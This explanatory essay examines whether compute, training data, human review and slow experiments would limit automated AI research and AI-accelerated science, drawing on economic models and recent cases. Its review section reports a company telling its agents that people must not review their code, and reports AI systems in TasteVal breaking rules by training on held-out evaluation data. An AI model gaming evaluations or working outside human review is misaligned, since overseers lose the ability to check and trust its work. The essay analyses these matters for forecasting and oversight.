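A short delay could matter more than it does now, even if ideas keep spreading as fast. If the leading company's progress became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would be missing advances that take 40 months at today's pace. The rival would still be that far behind even if it matched the leader's speed.

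## Compute, data and human judgement as limits on automated AI research

Even if an AI company could train new researchers for free, and they could instantly share everything they learned, they would still need chips to test their ideas and data to train the next model. Someone or something would also have to choose the problems and check the results.

### Substitutes and complements

A shortage of chips slows research less if careful thinking can replace some experiments. Labour and compute are then substitutes, since a researcher with few chips might design one careful experiment instead of running ten careless ones. But if every idea needs its own test, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers only lengthen the queue for chips.

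Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The usual formula for combining them is

F = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective amount of research, C is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. In this example, C and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and L then rises to 100 while C stays fixed.

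If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and a hundredfold increase in labour raises F to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. A second hundredfold increase raises it to about 2,550. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the same two increases raise F only to 1.98 and then 2.00. In this case F cannot exceed 2, however much labour is added.

| σ | Research with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
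| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to a feedback loop with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the threshold for returns to research (r) stays at 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. A loop with σ just below 1 could still speed up greatly before nearing its ceiling.

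### Two readings of the same spending

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and its share of spending rose. If staff and compute were complements, that share would have fallen. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is 2.58.

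The second version of the analysis counts large experiments instead of raw computing. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, so the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute used to train leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as they became more expensive, as they would if experiments were a complement to labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

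There is some reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it reversed the conclusion. However, the data behind both versions are poor. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would not affect the estimates if the true fraction stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a constant fraction implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

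Later figures suggest research takes far more compute than that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
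| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. At OpenAI, this other spending came to about nine dollars for every dollar spent on final training, while Whitfill and Wu had assumed one dollar for every three spent on final training. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the spending.

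A company that divides its compute as OpenAI does could do little to ease a compute shortage by postponing its final training runs, since that would free only about 11% more compute for everything else. However, heavy spending on experiments does not show that researchers need to run so many.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on σ inconclusive and suggest that AI companies measure it directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

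Small changes in labour may not reveal much about σ, though. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, a difference that managers' guesses could easily miss. With a hundred times the labour, research rises 30-fold if σ is 2 but only twofold if σ is 0.5. A company could test a change that large by running a hundred times as many agents, although none could hire that many people for a trial.

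### Getting more from the same chips

Sceptics of a software-driven explosion often take their estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which would cap AI software progress at roughly six times its current speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such estimates are a poor guide. He notes that they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could raise research labour by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because companies reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful.

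Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, and that σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and it depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, the maximum speed-up at a σ of 0.83 would drop from 32 times to under 8, which is below the minimum he finds plausible.

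His more specific replies describe ways to learn more from fixed hardware, such as running smaller experiments and extrapolating. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is historical evidence, not a controlled test, and Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved faster at large scales, which is evidence against his argument. A single improvement in extrapolation would also help only once. If tests at a thousandth of full size became reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed multiplier like this does not change the condition for acceleration. To change it, useful experiments would have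 to keep getting smaller relative to the models they were about.

Better choice of experiments has been tested most directly, in TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the best human experts did. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability that better experimental taste alone would lead to singular growth rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that the test represents frontier research. The test also measures only how quickly a researcher gets results from experiments run one after another, whereas a company with thousands of chips can run many at once.

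*PrimeScientist* (2026) compares an agent that plans which directions to pursue with one that does not. With the same total token budget for each task, planning cut the number of research attempts across six tasks from 158 to 112, with comparable or better results. Planning replaced some of the attempts, although it used a substantial part of the budget itself. In *ResearchGym*, by contrast, agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent further compute on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments, so more compute would not have helped them much.

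Davidson also replies that efficiency gains mean experiments need less compute. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, the same chips can now train the model more than 20 times as often as when the contest began. But this helps only while researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability. If they always need to test near the frontier, and the company uses every efficiency gain to make its best models more capable, each test still takes the same share of the chips. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments need to grow with frontier models.

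Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects a shortage of compute to matter little at first and a great deal later. However, it may have a noticeable effect even at the start, since by his formula a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold if σ is 1 but only about tenfold if σ is 0.83.

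### Training data above the human level

Models also need data to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers three possible shortages: too little data of a familiar kind, data whose quality is too low, and no data on some skills.

Forethought doubts that a limited quantity of data would stop the loop, because better algorithms can reach the same capability with less data and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure. They cite research on both sides, including a finding that most algorithmic progress has come from using data more efficiently. Forethought also concedes that some algorithms may work better only when training uses both more compute and more data. If progress would be half as fast without growth in both, r would halve, which could easily stop the loop from accelerating.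 Forethought classes this as a compute problem because compute would stay fixed.

Data quality is harder to keep improving. Developers now filter out poor text, pay experts to record their work step by step, and have models rebuild software that people wrote. These methods all rely on skills people already have. Once models are better researchers than any human, people can no longer give them examples to imitate.

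Models could still produce better data than people in at least two ways. A model could think about a problem for hours, and the developer could train its successor to reach the same answer quickly and then go further. Developers can also reward a model for solving problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a developer can multiply two large prime numbers, ask a model to recover them, and check its answer instantly without knowing a good method for finding it. Forethought notes that reward-based training already produces some data above the human level. Such training works less well when the answer is hard to check, such as whether a research direction is promising.

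Making such data uses compute that could have gone to experiments. The need for it may also matter more than it seems, because Forethought thinks much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress could come from better data. If so, forecasts that extend the trend would rely on a source of improvement that is about to require more compute.

Forethought replies that the extra time needed for better data would lengthen every later step by the same proportion, so it would slow the loop but not change whether progress speeds up. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency would have taken 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months. If better data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 16.8 and 15.6 months, and progress still speeds up. But this depends on the multiplier staying at 1.5. If it grew by 10% with each doubling, each doubling would take 2–3% longer than the last, and progress would slow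 down. Forethought gives little evidence for a constant multiplier beyond the general argument that each stage faces the same difficulty.

New methods create a shortage of training data. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. A method that an AI system invented last week has no such literature, and models learn poorly from a few examples. An automated researcher might therefore match people on today's methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. Developers could generate a large and varied set of examples, though artificial data often teaches less well than a mixture that includes human work. They could also stay with familiar methods, but would then miss better ones.

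Forethought would be surprised if all these problems together more than doubled the time an explosion takes. It is less confident about their effect on the period before one. Companies have plenty of data on programming but much less on research judgement. If skills learned on one task carry over poorly to others, companies may have to build training material for most parts of the research process before they can automate it.

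### Work left to people

A few tasks that only people can do may hold back everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, and leaves out experimental compute to focus on labour. In this model, cheaper AI systems supply more labour for the tasks they can already do. More capable systems also reduce the share of tasks that only people can do, whereas adding copies does not. If that share shrinks by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in technology, it halves each time technology improves fourfold.

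Choosing problems is probably the least tested of these tasks. TasteVal gives models the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that most other tests of research judgement rely on past work, either asking models to rank finished papers or matching their ideas to papers that later became influential. A model may already have learned opinions about such work. To test how well a model chooses problems, a company would have to fund both the projects the model picked and the ones it rejected, then wait to see which succeeded.

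Evidence on checking is much better, at least for code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but its reviewers could not keep up.

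| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful review per person did not increase, but this did not limit output because the company accepted more pull requests without it. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

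Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company makes business software, where customers may soon notice a fault, whereas a subtle error in an AI training experiment could mislead researchers for months without breaking anything.

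Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate dropped below 30%. People had reviewed only about half of that group's work before AI agents were in use, so automation does not explain the whole difference.

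Automated review has not clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers thought AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because the teams with the heaviest load were the most likely to adopt it. At least one company, StrongDM, has gone further and told its agents that people must not review their code.

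Some checks need no human judgement. A program can test whether code runs, whether it is faster, and whether an experiment gives the same result when repeated. AI systems can also look for known kinds of cheating. In TasteVal, an AI auditor searched every run for submissions that broke the rules, and people examined only the ones it flagged. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. Using the auditor saved a great deal of human work, but nobody would have seen a violation that it missed.

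It is harder to automate judgements about whether a test measures the right thing and whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one. An AI reviewer can give an opinion on both, but a copy of the system that did the work may share that system's mistaken assumptions. A different model would help only if it made different mistakes.

People can still monitor overall quality without checking every change. If 1% of changes contain a serious fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are 10,000 changes in total or 10 million. The amount of human review therefore doesn't have to grow with output, as long as careful reviewers can recognise the faults. But with 10 million changes, reviewing that sample would miss nearly all of the 100,000 faulty ones, and later research could build on them before anyone found the faults.

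## How much faster other sciences could go

AI research suits automated researchers unusually well because most of its experiments are programs. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a doctor testing a drug has to wait to see whether patients recover. Researchers who thought a thousand times as fast would still have to wait for both.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a process speeds up. If a share *s* of a project's time stays the same and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes

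1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. However large *k* gets, this can never exceed 1/*s*.

| Share of time that stays the same | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The first row matches an example in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a biomedical project, doing both 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. Other steps take much longer. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, recruiting patients can take years, and some mouse studies give no useful result until the animals have aged.

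Mathematics can avoid most of these delays. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model found the solution in 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Formalising a proof means translating it into a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step.

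Human review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. With half a year of review, the Navier–Stokes project would have lasted about 4,470 hours, and finding the solution instantly would have saved only 2% of that. With the software check, the project took 105 hours, which is about 43 times faster. Faster computers could shorten both finding the solution and checking it.

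A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). Anthropic says the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That is a 10,000-fold speed-up, but ten weeks is only 1–2% of the development time. If trials take six years of a 12-year project and can't be shortened, AI systems could at most halve the total time, even if they did everything else instantly.

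### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant enough. On average, the model used about as much computing per result as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

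The model found the proofs, and OpenAI's researchers organised and documented them. People had done more of the writing for ten earlier results, which OpenAI released in August. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments at a total cost of about $2,000, and people used it to turn them into manuscripts. The model then formalised them.

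It is less clear who chose the October problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had generated these questions itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model also chose some of the problems, a task that most tests of AI research leave to people.

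Checking the manuscripts has been much slower than producing them. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 of the 722 (22%) had been checked in Lean two days after the release. Later reports say about 42% of the main results have been checked. The two figures may describe nearly the same proofs, since 42% of 372 families is 156, which is close to 162.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

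Even a perfect Lean check can confirm only that an argument is logically sound, not that the result is new or important, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

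The Lean code can also prove something different from what people think it proves. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code for the Navier–Stokes solution does not match the published paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two solutions. So mathematicians had spent a month studying a paper that Lean had not checked.

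How much AI speeds up mathematics depends on when a result counts as finished. Checking a proof in Lean can take hours, but people may need months to understand the proof well enough to build on it. In late October, OpenAI claimed a result on another famous problem, concerning the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct.

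Some of the delay comes from how mathematicians organise review. The First Proof team, which tests AI systems on new research problems, paid experts to meet at Harvard and grade the answers, which took them two days. Automated mathematicians might also skip much of the wait by using a formalised theorem in their next proof as soon as software had checked it, provided that the formal statement meant what they thought it meant. Mathematics could then advance much faster than people could follow it.

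### Biology, medicine and materials

Anthropic's best-known biological result comes from a laboratory it set up in spring 2026. Its scientists asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and narrowed them to 3,500, then to the 20 most promising, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

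People gave the initial instructions and carried out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does or whether it can edit genes, and other scientists have not formally reviewed the work.

The originality of the finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication describing the system, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover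 A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

Even if the agents made the discovery fully independently, they sped up only one part of the research. Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for the search. If the search took three months of a four-year project, doing it in a day would shorten the project by about 6%. The agents were not especially efficient either. If all 950 worked the whole time, they spent almost 20,000 hours in total, about ten years of full-time work for one person. They finished quickly because so many could search at once.

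Claude has also designed molecules that worked in laboratory tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had designed small proteins to stick to chosen targets. The designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, although Anthropic reported the results itself. Finding a protein that sticks to its target is an early step in developing some drugs, and much more work is needed to produce a medicine that is safe and works in patients.

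In a chemistry test from the same set of experiments, Claude turned measurements of a sample into a report in under 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report took more than 200 times as long, arriving four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for such a sample, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, so most of the four days must have gone on waiting or other work. A laboratory could get much of the same gain by giving the sample to a chemist straight away.

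Shortages in the laboratory can change an experiment as well as delay it. Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness and suggested how to test it. A reader of Blekhman's essay points out that Robin's plan called for material from the retina and cells taken directly from tissue, but the laboratory used beads and a standard cell line because they were quicker and easier to get.

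Blekhman's best example of a faster laboratory is Capable, a company in San Francisco that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its process, the design, relies mainly on AI. Capable built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. It is still hiring engineers to connect its robots.

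Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. The example also shows that *s* can change. Capable had little reason to pay veterinarians to stand by when each new design took weeks, but waiting for them mattered more once designs took hours. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, expects the next step to be AI systems that send thousands of designs to automated laboratories and learn from the results. Some delays will remain, since a 24-hour test can't reveal a side effect that takes a year to appear.

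Materials research has similar delays, but engineers can shorten more of them. Suppose a new battery has to survive 3,000 charges. The test takes more than eight years at one charge a day, but just over one year at eight a day. Faster charging may wear out the battery differently, however, so engineers also need a reliable way to predict from the faster test how long the battery will last in normal use. AI could help find one, but somebody would have to check it against batteries that had aged normally.

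### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" in a passage that Agrawal and colleagues quote.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few powerful discoveries, such as gene editing. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. Amodei thinks capable AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts it could reach 100 times, because experiments take time and many depend on earlier results.

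He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is roughly proportional to one over the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Better drugs would shorten recruitment, but not the time needed to see whether the benefit lasts.

Under Amdahl's law, a project can become ten times as fast only if the steps that nobody can shorten take up less than a tenth of its time. At that speed, a drug that now takes 10 to 15 years would have to reach patients in 12 to 18 months, including trials. That seems very hard for most drugs, but Amodei's forecast does not strictly require it. Amdahl's law limits how fast one project can finish, not how many can run at once or how many succeed. If one drug in ten now passes its trials and better designs raised that to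 five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, and twice as many trials would yield ten times as many. The first of these drugs would still arrive only after years, which is a serious problem for a forecast that covers only five to ten years.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast more broadly that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Their starting point is that the human research workforce grows slowly while the supply of AI labour grows many times faster, so total research effort would rise enormously once AI systems could do the work.

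The Bloom team estimates the returns to research in the whole US economy at 0.32, meaning that each doubling of research effort produces 0.32 doublings of technology. If technology normally improves by 2% a year, a century of progress is about 2.9 doublings, which would require research effort to double about nine times, or grow nearly 500-fold. To fit that progress into ten years, effort would have to double every 13 months. The supply of AI labour could plausibly grow that fast for a while. Laboratories, trial patients and test equipment would be much harder to multiply by 500, and past growth in research effort included these as well as people.

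### When the slowest step governs

Agrawal and colleagues divide scientific work into four stages: choosing questions, having ideas, designing tests or products, and testing them. Their model multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science. They warn that a bottleneck in any stage can hold back the whole process, but bottlenecks are less severe in their formula than this suggests, because doubling the productivity of design doubles the output of science even if testing gets no better.

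In a strict bottleneck model, by contrast, the slowest stage sets the output. If a field can produce 100 questions, 50 ideas, 20 designs and 10 tests a year, it completes 10 projects a year. Making design 100 times as fast would not change that number, but doubling the number of tests would double it. Real research falls somewhere between the two models, because better designs can make each test more likely to succeed without making testing any faster.

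Charles Jones, whose equation describes the feedback loop in AI research, has recently applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he finds that even infinite automation of all mental work, which makes up about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. This is Amdahl's law with *s* equal to two-thirds. In a detailed model he built with Christopher Tonetti, growth eventually accelerates, but very gradually, because the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the rest.

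Daron Acemoglu, another growth economist, expects AI to raise total output by at most 0.9% over ten years. The table compares these estimates with faster growth rates, assuming output would otherwise grow 2% a year.

| Estimate or scenario | Output compared with the path without it |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.9% higher after 10 years |
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% higher after 20 years, 19% after 40 |
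| Growth doubles to 4% a year | 21% higher after 10 years |
| Growth rises to 10% a year | 113% higher after 10 years |
| A century of growth in a decade | about six times as high after 10 years |

Agrawal and colleagues would call even a doubling of growth to 4% a year transformational. Jones has used 10% in a thought experiment about the risks of AI, not as a forecast. The last row would require growth of about 22% a year.

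These numbers are weaker evidence about the speed of science than they seem. Acemoglu leaves out changes to how science is done because he doesn't expect large ones within ten years. The 50% figure assumes the other two-thirds of the economy stays as productive as before, but new discoveries could make it more productive. Science could also speed up a great deal before the economy does, because a new material adds nothing to output until someone builds a factory for it.

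Automating physical work might matter more to growth than automating research. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth by itself. Automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

### When progress in one field helps another

The slowest-step models ask what holds a project or an economy back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study what happens when fields also help one another. Better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. In their model, two kinds of feedback counteract the fishing-out effect:

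- **Technological feedback:** research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive.
- **Economic feedback:** better technology raises output, and the extra income pays for more research.

Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two is enough to overcome diminishing returns. By "explosive", the authors mean faster than exponential.

For example, suppose two fields are identical, and each time technology doubles in both, a field's own improvements bring it 0.6 of a further doubling in the same time. Improvements in the other field add 0.3, and extra spending adds 0.2. The total is 1.1, which is above 1, so growth speeds up, although none of the three would be enough by itself. If the other field added only 0.1, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow down.

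The authors also run what they call a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a very strong assumption, and the six years exclude the time needed to achieve it. Chip factories and laboratories would probably also keep rounds of improvement from shortening fast enough for a real singularity.

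According to the authors, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Amdahl's law shows why the speed matters. If people do half of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, progress can at most double. If people do a quarter, the maximum is four times the original speed, and if they do an eighth, it is eight times. Progress would level off there if the human share stayed at an eighth. But if the share kept halving every year, the limit would double every year and might never stop progress from accelerating.

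The most important disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is probably over how quickly the tasks that people continue to do will disappear. These tasks are the source of the slow growth Jones and Tonetti predict, and both sides accept that they limit overall growth. Recent progress in software is weak evidence about how soon the tasks that require manual work, patients or permission will disappear.

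The links between fields are also hard to measure, and some are weak. Many physicists have little use for a proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound, because the theory's predictions already match their data. Another of OpenAI's October results, a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, might have more influence on other fields. The hypothesis is a widely held assumption about how fast certain problems can be solved, and it matters in fields from computational biology to database design.

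### Fields where results are easy to check

AI may advance quickly in mathematics and programming while other sciences change much less. This would be a wider version of the gap between narrow and broad abilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A developer can reward a model millions of times for proofs that pass a software check, but nobody can run millions of clinical trials to teach it which drugs work. Its medical judgement has to come from existing data or from skills that carry over from other subjects.

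Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in areas of physics where few observations contradict current theories. But testing could still limit progress in biology, because AI may find thousands of promising molecules in the data, far more than laboratories can test.

Scientists may then move towards the questions that AI handles well. Suppose a group can finish either ten projects that software can check or one that needs a long experiment. If AI makes the checkable projects ten times as fast, the group could finish 100 of them in the time the experiment takes. A group that needs publications to win grants would then have a strong reason to drop the experiment, even if it was more important.

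Qianyue Hao and colleagues found some evidence of such a shift in a study of about 41 million natural science papers, published in *Nature* in 2026. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but the range of topics studied by scientists as a whole shrank by almost 5% as AI use spread. Most of the papers that used AI relied on older forms of machine learning, which need large datasets, so language models might have a different effect. The more recent trends in Nee and colleagues' data showed no clear break.

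OpenAI could provide better evidence from mathematics. Its model failed on thousands of problems, and Sutherland has asked the company to publish them alongside the successes. Mathematicians could then see whether the failures were concentrated in particular areas or kinds of question.
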